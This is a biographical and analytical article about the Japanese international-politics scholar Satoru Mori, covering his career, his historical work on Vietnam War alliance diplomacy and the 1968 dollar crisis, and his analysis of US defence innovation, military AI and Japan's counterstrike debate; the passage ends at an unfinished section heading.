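# Satoru Mori (森聡): career and work, from Vietnam War diplomacy to US–China technology rivalry

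## Career: the Foreign Ministry, Hosei, Keio and the policy institutes

Satoru Mori (森聡) is a Japanese scholar of international politics who works on American foreign and defence policy. He is a professor in the Faculty of Law at Keio University in Tokyo and deputy director of the Keio Center for Strategy, the university's think tank. He was an official in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs before becoming an academic, and moved to Keio in 2022 from Hosei University, also in Tokyo. His Nippon.com author profile, *Mori Satoru* (2024), gives his year of birth as 1972. He is also a senior fellow at the Nakasone Peace Institute, a Tokyo think tank. The institute's *MORI Satoru* (2024) lists his subjects as US strategy in Asia, the history of US defence strategy in the Cold War, and American defence innovation and its implications for allies. Defence innovation here means raising military capability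 by combining new technology with new ways of fighting and new organisation.

Some outdated online profiles still place Mori at Hosei. researchmap's *Satoru MORI*, an entry in a Japanese directory of researchers, lists his Hosei chair as running from April 2010 to the present, but its lists of papers and talks stop in October 2019. Keio University's *Mori, Satoru* lists seminars he teaches there in 2026, and *MORI Satoru*, in the National Institute of Informatics' research-grants database, also gives Keio as his affiliation for that year.

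### Why American strategy is a Japanese subject

Japan relies on the United States for much of its defence. Under the 1960 security treaty, the United States promises to help defend Japan, and Japan lets American forces use bases on its territory. People in Tokyo often describe the division of labour as shield and spear, with the Self-Defense Forces protecting the country and American forces supplying most of the long-range striking power, backed by nuclear weapons. Japan has no nuclear weapons and officially holds to an "exclusively defence-oriented" policy. So when Washington changes its war plans or moves its forces, Japan's position changes too, whether or not Washington consulted Tokyo. A Japanese planner who wants to know what help would arrive in a war over Taiwan, and how soon, has to study American strategy about as closely as Japanese strategy.

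Japanese experts disagree about how far Japan should rely on the United States for striking power. In 2022 the government asked some fifty outside experts what a new national security strategy should contain, and the Cabinet Secretariat summarised their answers in *新たな国家安全保障戦略等の策定に関する有識者との意見交換*. One expert opposed giving Japan its own means to strike back at an attacker, arguing that such weapons would deter only an enemy who expected unacceptable damage from them. This expert preferred to improve Japan's missile defences and keep the threat of American retaliation credible. Another wanted Japan to be able to hit an enemy's missile launchers, and held that this would leave the basic division of roles with the United States unchanged. Both arguments depend on a judgement about what American forces would do. A third expert complained that Japan buys too many of its imported weapons from the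 United States, at high and rising prices, often late, and with components the Americans will not open for inspection.

Donald Trump's return to the presidency has made the judgement harder. Fumiaki Kubo (2026), in *How Should Japan Deal with Trump's America?*, holds that Japan must stay focused on the alliance despite the uncertainty, while strengthening ties with other like-minded partners. (Mori took part in a research project on American party politics that Kubo led, funded from 2021 to 2025.) *Japan should boost strategic autonomy regardless of U.S. politics*, an analyst's article in Japan Today, put more weight on self-reliance, arguing that Trump would probably stay unpredictable for his two remaining years even though the Democrats had won the 2026 midterm elections by a landslide.

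### Law degrees, the ministry and the doctorate

Mori first studied law, earning an LL.B. at Kyoto University and then master's degrees from Kyoto in March 1997 and Columbia Law School in New York in June 1998. researchmap lists a job from April 1996 to October 2001 without naming the employer, which was very probably the Foreign Ministry. Profiles by the Nakasone Peace Institute and Nippon.com both call Mori a former ministry official and mention no other employer from those years, and this is the only job on researchmap's list that began before his doctoral study. But neither profile gives dates for his ministry service, so matching it to this job is an inference.

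Mori received both master's degrees during that period. The ministry regularly sends young diplomats to foreign universities as part of their training, which would explain the Columbia degree. The Kyoto degree is harder to explain because he received it only eleven months after starting the job. He may have begun the course earlier and finished it while employed, but this is not clear from the profiles.

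He left the job in October 2001 and was a doctoral student at the University of Tokyo from April 2002 to July 2007. By the end of his studies, his field was diplomatic history and international politics. In October 2006 he gave a paper at a session on American alliance diplomacy in the Cold War and started another post, not named on researchmap, which he held until March 2008. His book on alliance diplomacy in the Vietnam War came out in 2009 and later won a prize from the Japanese Association of American Studies.

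### Hosei and Keio

Hosei hired Mori as an associate professor in the Department of Global Politics of its Faculty of Law in April 2008 and made him a full professor in April 2010. NII lists him at the University of Tokyo in 2010, but the other profiles list him at Hosei throughout. The NII listing seems to come from a grant-funded project on German politics since reunification, which Mori co-led from 2008 to 2010 and which the University of Tokyo hosted.

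Mori spent a sabbatical in the United States as a visiting researcher, at George Washington University from June 2013 and at Princeton from October 2014, with both stays ending in March 2015. (These months come from matching researchmap entries that have no descriptions to the years in the Nakasone profile.) The research grant he led at the time was still for historical work, on détente and globalisation in the 1960s and 1970s, but his later projects are more about the present. By 2018 the Foreign Ministry, his former employer, was inviting him to speak on the current state of American defence innovation. From 2019 to 2021 he was on a team led by Nobumasa Akiyama of Hitotsubashi University that studied emerging technologies and international order.

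Mori moved to Keio in 2022, probably in April, when the Japanese academic year begins, because the Cabinet Secretariat's record of a meeting on 16 February that year still describes him as a Hosei professor. He teaches in Keio's Department of Political Science and is a member of its strategy centre. According to Keio University's *Keio Centre for Strategy* (2026), the centre brings together academics, business and government, runs joint research and publishes in Japanese and English. Its other listed members are Yuichi Hosoya and Michito Tsuruoka.

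### Inside government

Mori has advised the National Security Secretariat and the Ministry of Defense. The secretariat is part of the Cabinet Secretariat, the prime minister's central staff, and coordinates foreign and defence policy across ministries. Mori was a senior fellow there from 2016 to 2019 and kept his Hosei chair throughout. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *安全保障研究グループ* includes a profile of a cyber-security specialist who held the same fellowship from 2017 to 2019 while also doing research at the Nakasone institute. The role seems to have been part-time expert advice, with no authority over policy.

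His part in the 2022 consultation is better documented. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced in December 2021 that Japan would rewrite its three main strategic documents (the National Security Strategy, the defence guidelines and the five-year defence build-up plan) within about a year. Officials from the secretariat, the Foreign Ministry and the Ministry of Defense held seventeen sessions with experts between January and July 2022. Mori spoke at the fourth, on new technologies that matter for security, together with Heigo Sato of Takushoku University and Ken Jimbo of Keio. The officials attending included the head of the secretariat, the directors of the main policy bureaus in both ministries and a planner from the military's Joint Staff.

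The Cabinet Secretariat published opinions without names, so what Mori told them is not public. One entry sounds like him because it is close to the definition of defence innovation given above. The speaker warned that buying new systems is not enough, and that the military must also work out new operating concepts, set up the right command organisation and train people to run the equipment. But several specialists on military technology took part in the sessions, and any of them could have made the point.

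The consultation also covered two ideas that run through Mori's later work. One is economic security, which means protecting a country from harm or pressure that comes through trade, investment, supply chains and technology. If Japan buys an essential part from a single foreign supplier, the supplier's government can cut it off in a dispute. The experts wanted the state to find such chokepoints and secure supplies of strategic goods, and several favoured building supply chains among allies and friendly countries. One expert conceded that it was unrealistic to remove every part from worrying countries from Japan's defence equipment. Another noted that American deliveries had also stalled during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, which is a reason to keep stockpiles and produce some goods at home. Some outside observers, including the regional specialist Kenneth Weinstein, now rank the economic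 side of the contest with China above the military one (Sweet, 2026, *How U.S. ties to Japan help manage rising challenge of China*).

Dual-use technology, such as AI or advanced chips, has both civilian and military uses. It ties economic security to defence because much of what a modern military needs now comes from commercial firms and university laboratories that don't see themselves as arms makers. Japan has had particular trouble drawing on these firms and laboratories. One participant who had worked on a project for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told officials that Japanese universities were still more reluctant than Western ones to join military research, although this reluctance was fading. Another said that many Japanese engineers would like to work on defence and dual-use projects, but that the defence ministry's procurement agency had too small a budget for them.

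Mori is also a member of the Ministry of Defense's New Defense Policy Roundtable, according to a Columbia University announcement of a talk by him. The McCain Institute's profile, *Satoru Mori*, lists the roundtable among several government advisory bodies on which he serves. Members can advise the ministry, but ministers and officials make the decisions.

### The two institutes

Mori has been a senior fellow at the Nakasone Peace Institute since 2018 and chairs its project on the Japan–US alliance. The institute and the Japan Institute of International Affairs are private, non-profit public-interest foundations that run research with Foreign Ministry subsidies. The Nakasone Peace Institute's *外交・安全保障調査研究事業費補助金 補助事業実績報告書*, a report to the ministry on one such grant, describes a three-year project, which ran to the end of fiscal 2022, on security threats that cross from the seas into space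 and cyberspace.

The Japan Institute of International Affairs' *「安全保障政策」研究会* lists Mori as an ordinary member of the institute's security policy group in fiscal 2015, under Matake Kamiya of the National Defense Academy. The group examined Japan's new security laws and the revised guidelines for military cooperation with the United States, followed American strategic debates that could affect US forces in Asia, and tested its conclusions in simulated crises. By December 2024 Mori was chairing the institute's security policy project.

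Project chairs at the Japan Institute of International Affairs help set the research questions as well as running seminars. According to *外交・安全保障調査研究事業費補助金 補助事業実績報告書（最終版）*, the institute's report to the Foreign Ministry for fiscal 2024, officials first explain what they need to know, and the institute's leaders then meet each study group's chair to agree on the questions. The groups hold meetings that diplomats may attend as observers, and publish short papers or recommendations. Across the programme's three groups, ministry and embassy staff accounted for 255 attendances that year. The institute is legally private, but its research agenda is very close to the ministry's.

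One of those groups, on traditional security risks, spent the year studying the danger of two simultaneous wars in Asia. In January 2025 its members simulated a Chinese attack on Taiwan in a small closed exercise and concluded that North Korea was unlikely to open a second front. They left the reverse case, in which a war in Korea tempts China to act, for later study. The group also produced two papers on US foreign policy under Trump. Mori wrote one, finished in March 2025, on the implications of the second Trump administration's security policy.

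Japan is revising its strategy again. According to Japan Today's *Japan eyes stronger denial capabilities with U.S. under defense policy*, government sources expect the new defence strategy, due in late 2026, to call for closer coordination with the United States, and officials are considering a pledge to strengthen the capabilities that would stop an attack from succeeding. Mori is less visible in this round than he was in 2022. A government panel on security and national strength met at the prime minister's office on 8 June 2026, and the Cabinet Secretariat's *総合的な国力から安全保障を考える有識者会議（第２回） 議事要旨* (2026) lists fourteen experts present, including Hosoya, Mori's colleague at the Keio centre, but not Mori himself.

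## Allies, the dollar and American choices in Vietnam

Mori began his academic career as a historian of the Vietnam War. His two main works on the war are about pressures on Washington from outside Vietnam. A 2009 book covers British and French diplomacy, and a 2012 article covers falling confidence in the dollar.

### The 2009 book

*ヴェトナム戦争と同盟外交* (The Vietnam War and Alliance Diplomacy) is a heavily revised version of Mori's doctoral thesis. It examines how British and French peace initiatives affected American policy from 1964 to 1968. Going by the chapter titles in CiNii, the catalogue of Japan's academic libraries, each of the four main chapters covers a change in the American position and the diplomacy around it.

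The first chapter covers February to April 1965, when Washington declared itself willing to talk. Johnson offered "unconditional discussions" in a speech that April. The second covers August 1965 to October 1966 and discusses an American statement of intent to withdraw, along with French and Soviet diplomacy. The statement is very probably the Manila declaration of October 1966, in which the United States and its partners in the war promised to leave within six months if the North withdrew its forces and the violence died down. The month before, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, had publicly called for an American commitment to withdraw.

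The third chapter covers British and Soviet efforts to soften the terms for a ceasefire between October 1966 and June 1967. The best-known episode took place in London in February 1967, when Prime Minister Harold Wilson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, looked for terms that both Washington and Hanoi could accept. Wilson gave Kosygin a draft under which the bombing would end once North Vietnam gave an assurance that it would stop sending troops south. The White House then toughened the draft to require that the troop movements stop before the bombing would end. The last chapter covers July 1967 to the bombing decision of March 1968 and returns to French diplomacy. In the summer of 1967, two Frenchmen with contacts in Hanoi carried an American offer there on behalf of Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor.

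These titles identify the American moves that Mori examines, but not how much of the explanation he gives to London and Paris.

Britain wanted to prevent escalation and help end the war without breaking with the United States. It had co-chaired the 1954 Geneva conference on Indochina with the Soviet Union, which gave it a reason to approach Moscow. But it had little to bargain with. Johnson wanted British troops in Vietnam, but Peter Brush notes in a review of Sylvia Ellis's 2004 book on Anglo-American relations that Johnson could not get even limited military support. Tarling, in *The British and the Vietnam War*, concludes from British archives that London had little, if any, influence on Washington.

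France disagreed with the war more fundamentally. De Gaulle wanted to neutralise Vietnam, keeping it out of both Cold War blocs. According to Yuko Torikata's *The French Proposition of Neutralization on Vietnam* (2001), Washington rejected the idea as a risk to Western security. Torikata's *The Cold War and De Gaulle's Idea of Neutralization on Vietnam* (2003) traces the disagreement to how each side understood the conflict, de Gaulle in terms of the balance of power and the Americans as part of the contest with communism. De Gaulle also criticised American policy in public, which Wilson mostly avoided.

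None of this diplomacy ended the war. *International Peace Initiatives* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, recounts many failed peace efforts by governments, the United Nations and private individuals in the roughly three years before Washington and Hanoi began direct talks. But a mediator who fails to get a settlement can still affect what one side offers, or when. The American steps in Mori's chapter titles are all changes of this kind, so allies could have influenced them even though the peace efforts failed. Such influence is harder to reconcile with Tarling's judgement, at least in Britain's case.

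The book won the 15th Hiroshi Shimizu Prize for Distinguished Academic Work, according to the Nakasone Peace Institute. The institute later gave Mori its own award, for policy work as well as history. In *Recipients of the Eleventh Nakasone Yasuhiro Award*, it praised the book for its "meticulous verification" of American, French and British perspectives. This praise is for careful research and doesn't show whether the judges thought the allies had changed American policy.

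### How a weak dollar could stop the bombing

In the 2012 article Mori returned to the March 1968 decision and explained it by the state of the dollar. He summarised the argument four years later in a report on a research grant, *1960-1970年代にかけてのデタントとグローバリゼーションをめぐる国際政治史* (2016). (The article is probably the one that researchmap lists in the University of Tokyo Journal of Law and Politics for May 2012, although the grant report dates it to August.)

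The argument starts from the American balance-of-payments deficit, which meant more dollars were leaving the United States than returning. American forces based in Europe and Asia spent dollars there, and by the late 1950s the outflow was already causing repeated "dollar crises". The Vietnam War increased the outflow from the mid-1960s. This was dangerous because the United States had promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, so every billion dollars they handed in would reduce the American gold reserve by about 890 tonnes.

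Other countries needed dollars for trade, so they welcomed some outflow from the United States. But the more dollars they held, the less able the United States was to redeem them all for gold. Anyone who expected Washington to stop redeeming dollars, or to raise the price of gold, had a reason to buy gold first. Their buying further reduced the gold reserves that backed the dollar, much as withdrawals can bring down a bank.

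The government's possible remedies were to raise taxes to restrain spending and imports, limit American investment abroad, or get allies to pay more of the cost of American bases. Johnson had asked Congress for a tax surcharge in 1967 and still did not have it in March 1968. He had imposed controls on foreign investment at the start of 1968. Britain had devalued the pound in November 1967, and many investors thought the dollar would be next.

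The run on gold peaked in mid-March. The United States and its partners were selling gold in London to hold the market price at $35, and on 14 March alone buyers took several hundred million dollars' worth. Britain closed the London market the next day at Washington's request. Over the weekend the central banks agreed to stop supplying private buyers but keep trading with one another at $35.

Five days before the peak, Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, reported to him on a meeting of outside financial experts, the Dillon Committee. According to the *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* (1968), they thought the tax bill was essential and unanimously opposed raising the price of gold. A higher price would have made the reserve cover more dollars, but at the expense of governments that had held on to dollars when they could have asked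 for gold. Congress's delay of the tax bill and the experts' opposition to a higher gold price fit Mori's claim that Johnson halted the bombing because the government's measures against the dollar crisis had reached their limit.

As Mori describes it, Washington opened peace talks to calm speculation against the dollar by creating a prospect of ending the war. Hanoi refused to talk under bombing, so Johnson had to offer some kind of halt. The halt itself saved little money, since American aircraft mostly moved on to other targets.

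### How much of the bombing stopped

In his grant report, Mori calls the March decision a unilateral and unconditional halt. In the chapter title of his book he calls it partial, which is more accurate. In his speech of 31 March, Johnson ordered an end to attacks on North Vietnam except in the area just north of the demilitarised zone between North and South, where he said the enemy's build-up threatened allied positions. He said the halt covered almost 90 per cent of the North's population. American aircraft kept bombing the exempted area until Johnson ended all bombing of the North at the beginning of November.

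The halt was still "unconditional" in the narrower sense that Johnson did not require Hanoi to do anything first. But its limits matter for Mori's explanation, because a partial halt looks more like a bargaining move by a president who kept something back to offer later, while stopping all the bombing in March would have looked more like the act of a government with no options left.

### Is the dollar a rival explanation?

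Most accounts of the American turn towards leaving Vietnam begin with the Tet offensive. Seki Tomoda, who had covered the war as a correspondent, gave one such account at a 2012 seminar at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, published as *ベトナム戦争の再考*. On 30 January 1968, communist forces broke the new-year truce and attacked Saigon and most of the South's provincial capitals. They suffered heavy losses, but Americans watched the fighting on television and public opinion turned against the war. In Tomoda's account, this pushed American leaders towards getting out. Johnson then decided not to run again, and the Paris talks opened.

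Other accounts give more weight to Johnson's advisers and his political position. After Tet, the military asked for about 206,000 more troops, and the new defence secretary, Clark Clifford, came to doubt that more troops would win the war. In late March the Wise Men, a group of senior former officials, most of whom had supported the war the previous autumn, advised Johnson to begin disengaging. Johnson had also done badly in the New Hampshire primary, and Robert Kennedy had entered the race against him.

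The historian Robert Collins added the dollar to this list before Mori did, in a 1996 article summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Forgotten Economic Crisis of '68*. Collins called the 1968 economic crisis the most serious since the Great Depression and argued that it helped persuade Johnson to cap escalation in Vietnam and cut back his social programmes. This claim is weaker than Mori's and easier to defend, since it allows for other causes and concerns escalation in general rather than the bombing halt.

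The timing fits poorly with a purely financial explanation. Secretary of State Dean Rusk suggested a limited bombing halt in early March, before the gold rush peaked, arguing partly that bad weather would hamper raids on the North anyway. Johnson spoke two weeks after the central banks' agreement had stopped the worst of the gold losses. Mori could reply that the agreement gave only temporary relief, because the deficit behind the run remained and a bigger war would have made it worse.

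The dollar probably mattered most by making the alternative to talks look too expensive. Johnson probably could not have sent another 206,000 troops without a larger deficit, while Congress was still withholding the tax increase. Tet better explains why he faced the request for those troops and why so many advisers no longer believed that more troops would bring victory.

The financial explanation also overlaps with the one about advisers. Douglas Dillon, the former Treasury secretary who chaired the committee in Rostow's memorandum, was one of the Wise Men who met Johnson two weeks later. In his 31 March speech announcing the halt, Johnson also pressed for the tax bill and warned of a threat to the dollar's role in world trade. The dollar crisis therefore seems to belong alongside the usual explanations, but the evidence isn't strong enough for it to replace them.

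### From Vietnam to détente

The speech also caused trouble for Japan, which had little say in it. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato had publicly backed the American position in Vietnam since 1965. At the same 2012 seminar, Yasuaki Chijiwa said this was partly because Japan feared abandonment. After China tested a nuclear weapon in October 1964, he argued, Japan could not risk opposing a war its protector had started. The American ambassador in Tokyo reported that many Japanese had read the speech as an admission of defeat and the start of a withdrawal from Asia. His telegram, quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, added that people saw it as "pulling rug out from Sato", and that many of America's friends in Japan had begun to call for looser ties.

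In his next large project, Mori examined how American policy in one region changes relations with allies in another. He led six other historians on it from 2013 to 2015, with 11.5 million yen in direct funding. They used declassified documents from national archives in the United States, Britain, Germany and elsewhere to compare American policy in Western Europe, East Asia and the Middle East. They also studied public opinion and debates in Congress, and asked how the weak dollar, trade deficits and rising oil prices affected American defence strategy.

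Détente, an easing of tension, mostly refers in historians' writing to relations between the American and Soviet blocs from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Mori also includes the American opening to China. The project's main finding was that balance-of-payments deficits, a stagnating economy and complaints at home about excessive foreign commitments forced the United States to adjust its policies in several regions, and some of these changes contributed to détente.

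Washington pressed West Germany to offset the cost of American troops by buying American weapons or paying more towards the troops' upkeep, and made similar demands of Japan. In 1968 NATO issued the "Reykjavik signal", which invited the Soviet bloc to negotiate balanced cuts in conventional forces. This is the clearest link to détente, because a government that wanted to spend less on its army in Europe had a reason to seek an agreement with the Soviet bloc. In the Persian Gulf, Britain was withdrawing its forces and the United States was short of money itself, so American diplomats looked for a regional order based on newly independent states.

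Separate research supports the Japanese part of this. Kazuhiro Takahashi's book on the dollar and US–Japan relations covers 1959 to 1969, and Fan Yanfen, reviewing it in *Shirin*, describes how American measures to defend the currency were also aimed at Japan. For Europe, money was only one of the causes. In his report, Mori also attributes the Reykjavik signal to Soviet progress in nuclear weapons, which had made NATO's weakness in conventional forces more worrying. At the 2012 seminar, Keio's Kanji Akagi explained Nixon's détente policy by a relative decline in American power, which he measured by population, military size and industrial output, without reference to the balance of payments.

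The main source for the argument across regions is the summary in the grant report. None of the nine articles and books listed there has the payments deficit in its title, and several deal with single cases, such as nuclear sharing in NATO. Mori's chapter in one of the books, *冷戦と同盟* (2014), is about a later period, when a united Germany joined NATO. Naoki Kamimura, who reviewed the book, counts the chapter among its solid empirical studies of alliance politics.

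One American response in the report, largely separate from détente, was to begin developing new military technology. The Soviet Union was level in nuclear weapons and ahead in conventional forces, and the United States wanted to restore its ability to deter an attack. Mori gave a talk on this kind of "offset strategy" in January 2016, a few months before he submitted the report. The term is unrelated to the offset payments from Germany and Japan.

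## American defence innovation, military AI and Japan's defence

In January 2016 Mori gave a talk at a politics colloquium at Hosei, with a title that translates roughly as "America after military intervention and strategic competition among the great powers: restoring deterrence through an offset strategy". He listed it among the results of his grant for research on détente, although it was about current policy. The two subjects were related because the Pentagon officials he had begun to study were deliberately repeating what their predecessors had done against the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

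Kenichi Fujii (藤井健一, 2018), in *米国の第 3 のオフセット戦略*, published in the research journal of Japan's naval staff college, defined an offset strategy as an attempt to cancel an opponent's advantage in numbers by developing an advantage in quality. The United States relied on nuclear weapons for this in the 1950s and on precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft later. In November 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a Third Offset Strategy to regain a military edge over China and Russia, at first mainly through autonomy and AI. Fujii noted in 2018 that Japanese discussion of it was still limited, so Mori came to the subject early.

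In January 2017 he published an article in *Kokusai Mondai* (International Affairs) on autonomy in American defence plans. Another, "US Defense Innovation and Artificial Intelligence", appeared in *Asia-Pacific Review* in December 2018. Between the two, he held a fellowship at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. In a podcast there, Bean's *Japan-U.S. Defense Cooperation in the Innovation Age*, he and the American analyst Zack Cooper discussed how the two allies could stay militarily ahead of China. On 26 March 2019 he spoke on American defence innovation at a symposium held by the Air Self-Defense Force's research centre, which printed the talk in its journal.

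### What counts as innovation

Mori told the symposium that countries compete in arms by buying more of the weapons they already have, by turning fairly mature technology into new weapons, and by researching technology that may prove useful later. In his view, a country has innovated successfully only when it gains an advantage over its likely enemy and so strengthens deterrence.

Mori attributed to the Pentagon the view that a big jump in capability requires weapons made from new or existing technology, a new concept of operations (a plan for how forces will fight with them), and a command organisation that can carry out the concept. He traced this thinking to the last decade of the Cold War. American officials had recently added skilled people as a fourth requirement.

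NATO expected a Soviet-led army to attack West Germany in successive waves. NATO troops might stop the first wave but collapse under later ones. From about 1979 DARPA ran Assault Breaker, a project in which airborne radar would find tank columns far behind the front and missiles would scatter small guided munitions over them. Mori dates the successful test to December 1982. Meanwhile, the US Army's training and doctrine command was working on "deep strike", which meant hitting the later waves before they arrived. AirLand Battle combined the two in a doctrine under which the army and air force would fight at the front and far behind it at the same time. NATO then adopted a related concept, Follow-on Forces Attack.

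Soviet strategists feared that conventional weapons could now perform some of the tasks of nuclear ones, and wrote about a "military technical revolution". Andrew Marshall and Andrew Krepinevich, in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, adopted and modified the Soviet analysis. The lesson of the debate that followed, which military historians joined, was that technology produces no new fighting power unless concepts and organisation change too. Robert Work, who had developed ideas for an offset strategy at Washington think tanks, brought this lesson back into government when he became deputy defence secretary in 2014.

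The army published its AirLand Battle doctrine in August 1982, before the test that Mori mentions, so it wrote the doctrine for weapons it expected to get. This supports Mori's point that technology alone isn't enough. But the missiles and radar aircraft that grew out of Assault Breaker first saw combat in the 1991 Gulf War, and for most of the 1980s the new capability was still mostly a plan. Soviet alarm is the main evidence in his account that it deterred anyone. The example also shows little about command organisation, beyond the closer work between the two services.

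### Three responses to a shrinking lead

While American forces were fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, China and Russia acquired their own precision weapons and stealth aircraft. In Mori's view, China's "anti-access/area denial" forces, which are meant to keep American ships and aircraft away from its coast, had the capabilities of America's second offset strategy.

He identified three American responses. The first was Air-Sea Battle, an operational concept that reportedly included strikes deep inside mainland China and later faded. The second was the Third Offset Strategy. Its planners recognised that the best technology now often came from commercial firms, so the Pentagon could no longer keep it to itself as it had with DARPA's inventions. They also considered it outdated to spend thirty years on a single-purpose weapon, and wanted equipment with parts that could be swapped as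 technology improved. Under Ashton Carter, Hagel's successor, the Pentagon opened a Defense Innovation Unit in Silicon Valley and set up an advisory board of outsiders, including Google's Eric Schmidt. Mori groups the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new uses for existing weapons, with these reforms. According to NDU Press (2018), however, Carter had created it in 2012 as deputy secretary, before the Third Offset Strategy existed.

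The third response began around 2017, when it had become clear that China was investing heavily in the same fields. If everyone can get the technology, the advantage goes to whoever uses it best. Mori found this idea in the Pentagon's 2018 defence strategy and in the effort to link land, sea, air, space and cyber forces in "multi-domain operations". Harry Harris, the former American commander in the Pacific, wanted one network connecting every sensor to every weapon. The Trump administration dropped the name "Third Offset" but continued most of the work.

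The second and third responses rested on a premise that Mori dates to the start of the Third Offset Strategy, that no single blow would decide the competition and that it would have no end point. Stealth and precision weapons had given the United States a lead of twenty to thirty years. China was already investing in the next generation of technology and would catch up much sooner, so the United States would have to pull ahead repeatedly, with a shorter lead each time. Earlier offset strategies had not been meant to end the rivalry either. *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence* (Manea 2018) quotes William Perry, a former defence secretary, calling them part of a "broad holding strategy".

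The premise makes Mori's test of success harder to apply, because an innovation could pass it one year and fail it a few years later without anyone having made a mistake. The premise also favours a country that can keep paying and reorganising, which an ally of Japan's size would find harder to match than a single new weapon.

### Military AI in 2019 and since

AI was one of several candidates for the Third Offset. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of procurement, recalled that in early 2014 officials were considering long-range weapons, large numbers of cheap weapons, and autonomy, meaning machines that can act with little or no human control. Work chose autonomy at a meeting. By 2016 he was presenting a grand design in which learning machines, human–machine teams and networked autonomous weapons would be used in everything from sensors to logistics.

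Three years later Mori thought the plans were much more practical. The Pentagon had set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 and was starting with tasks that machine learning already did fairly well. These included analysing drone video and maintenance, where sensors on individual parts would help predict failures so that mechanics could inspect each machine when it needed it. The plans also covered cyber operations, radio spectrum management and drone swarms. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) describes a similar range of projects and adds that American forces were already using algorithms in Iraq and Syria to identify targets faster.

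Decision support was more ambitious. A commander fighting in several domains at once would receive far more raw data than anyone could absorb, so developers were working on software to display what was happening and suggest courses of action. Mori expected people to keep judging those suggestions. He also warned that developing a technology is different from getting a military to use it. Commanders can't rely on an AI system in operations if an enemy can easily deceive it, and he thought this might keep AI out of the work closest to combat. A targeting program that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher could kill everyone on board, whereas a mistake by a maintenance program usually leads to an unnecessary inspection or a broken part.

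Some of this is now out of date. The Pentagon merged the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center into a larger digital and AI office in 2022, while the Defense Innovation Unit remained and gained direct access to the secretary. Image analysis came to be used more directly in combat than Mori's warning suggested. Project Maven, which began in 2017 with drone video, grew into a system that helped American forces find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in early 2024, and NATO bought a version in 2025. Pentagon staff have also had access to commercial language models through a department-wide platform since December 2025, a use the 2019 list did not include.

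The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons still required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying how much is appropriate. The usefulness of drones in Ukraine renewed interest in large numbers of cheap weapons, which Work had passed over in 2014. In 2023 the Pentagon launched a programme called Replicator to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but it fell well short of that goal.

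### Working with one military and facing another

Mori drew two conclusions for Japan. The first is that new technology can change what deters an enemy, so a force that was once enough to prevent an attack may no longer be enough. The second is that, because the United States and China are in effect innovating against each other, Japan has to keep its forces able to work with the American military while building forces that can counter China's.

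The first of these tasks gets harder as the Americans automate. If American sensors pass targets directly to weapons through a shared network, a Japanese ship that can't join the network is much less useful, however good its missiles are. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation likewise argues that allies that adopt AI at different speeds may become unable to operate together, so they need common standards early. But in 2019 the Americans had not yet settled on a system that Japan could join. Mori had visited the US Indo-Pacific Command that month and heard that it was still experimenting with how to turn multi-domain operations into training and war plans.

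American export controls, which require permission to transfer certain goods or technology abroad, can also obstruct the cooperation with allies that the US government wants, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank where Work once held a senior post. CNAS finds that the mechanisms for developing technology with allies are often slow or underfunded as well.

### The case for counterstrike

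Mori's best-known proposal on the second task is that Japan acquire counterstrike capability, the ability to hit military targets on an attacker's territory after an attack on Japan has begun. He and Shinichi Kitaoka, a historian and former ambassador to the United Nations, made the case in a chapter of Harold, Hornung and colleagues (2022), *Japan's Possible Acquisition of Long-Range Land-Attack Missiles*, a RAND volume from a February 2021 conference. The Nakasone Peace Institute gives the chapter's title as "The Case for Japan Acquiring Counterstrike Capabilities: Limited Offensive Operations for a Defensive Strategy". As the subtitle suggests, Japan would attack targets abroad only to a limited extent and to defend itself.

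The wider argument for these weapons starts from the limits of missile defence, since an attacker can fire more missiles than Japan has interceptors. Mori also discussed these limits with Yoji Koda, a retired admiral, at the Nakasone Peace Institute's February 2022 session. The Diplomat (2022) assumed that at least a quarter of China's short- and medium-range ballistic missiles were aimed at Japan, and judged that even a doubled defence budget would not pay for enough interceptors or the people to operate them.

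Japan would also struggle to destroy the missiles before launch, since China and North Korea can move their launchers by road and fire solid-fuelled missiles at short notice. Supporters therefore came to favour using missile defences to intercept part of the first attack and then striking back to disrupt the next one, which reduces what an attacker can expect to gain.

This reasoning matters because participants at the RAND conference also asked whether Japan could plausibly deter China by retaliation, given China's size and nuclear weapons. It probably couldn't, but a limited counterstrike doesn't need to threaten unbearable damage if its purpose is to make the attack less likely to work. That is also a fair answer to the expert in the 2022 government consultation who held that such weapons deter only an enemy who fears unacceptable damage.

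Critics object mainly that counterstrike undermines Japan's exclusively defence-oriented policy. Hughes (2024) makes this case in the most detail, in *Japan's "Three National Security Documents" and Defense Capabilities*. Japanese governments have held since 1956 that the constitution allows strikes on missile bases if there is no other means of defence. But a month after the prime minister first took that position, the head of the defence agency said it covered a case where no American help came, which he thought very unlikely. Hughes argues that the limits on targets are also loose. To stop mobile missiles, Japan may have to attack command posts and other infrastructure, some of it in cities, and such strikes start to look like punishment.

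The government replies that Japan would strike only after an armed attack had occurred, never pre-emptively, and only with the minimum force necessary when no other suitable means were available. Prime Minister Kishida added that American forces might be too stretched to deal with every missile attack. This answers the legal objection reasonably well, since the 1956 position never ruled out such strikes altogether. It answers Hughes's practical objection less well, because the government has declined to define when an attack has "occurred" or which targets are off limits. Even the Associated Press report by Yamaguchi (2022), *Why Japan is boosting its arms budget and 'counterstrike capability'*, said the purpose was to "preempt enemy attacks", which the government rules out.

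Another worry is an arms race. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that missile programmes in North and South Korea had already spurred each other on, and Japan's could have a similar effect on China's. But China was building up its missile forces long before Japan decided to follow, so Japanese restraint would probably not have stopped it.

### What Japan decided

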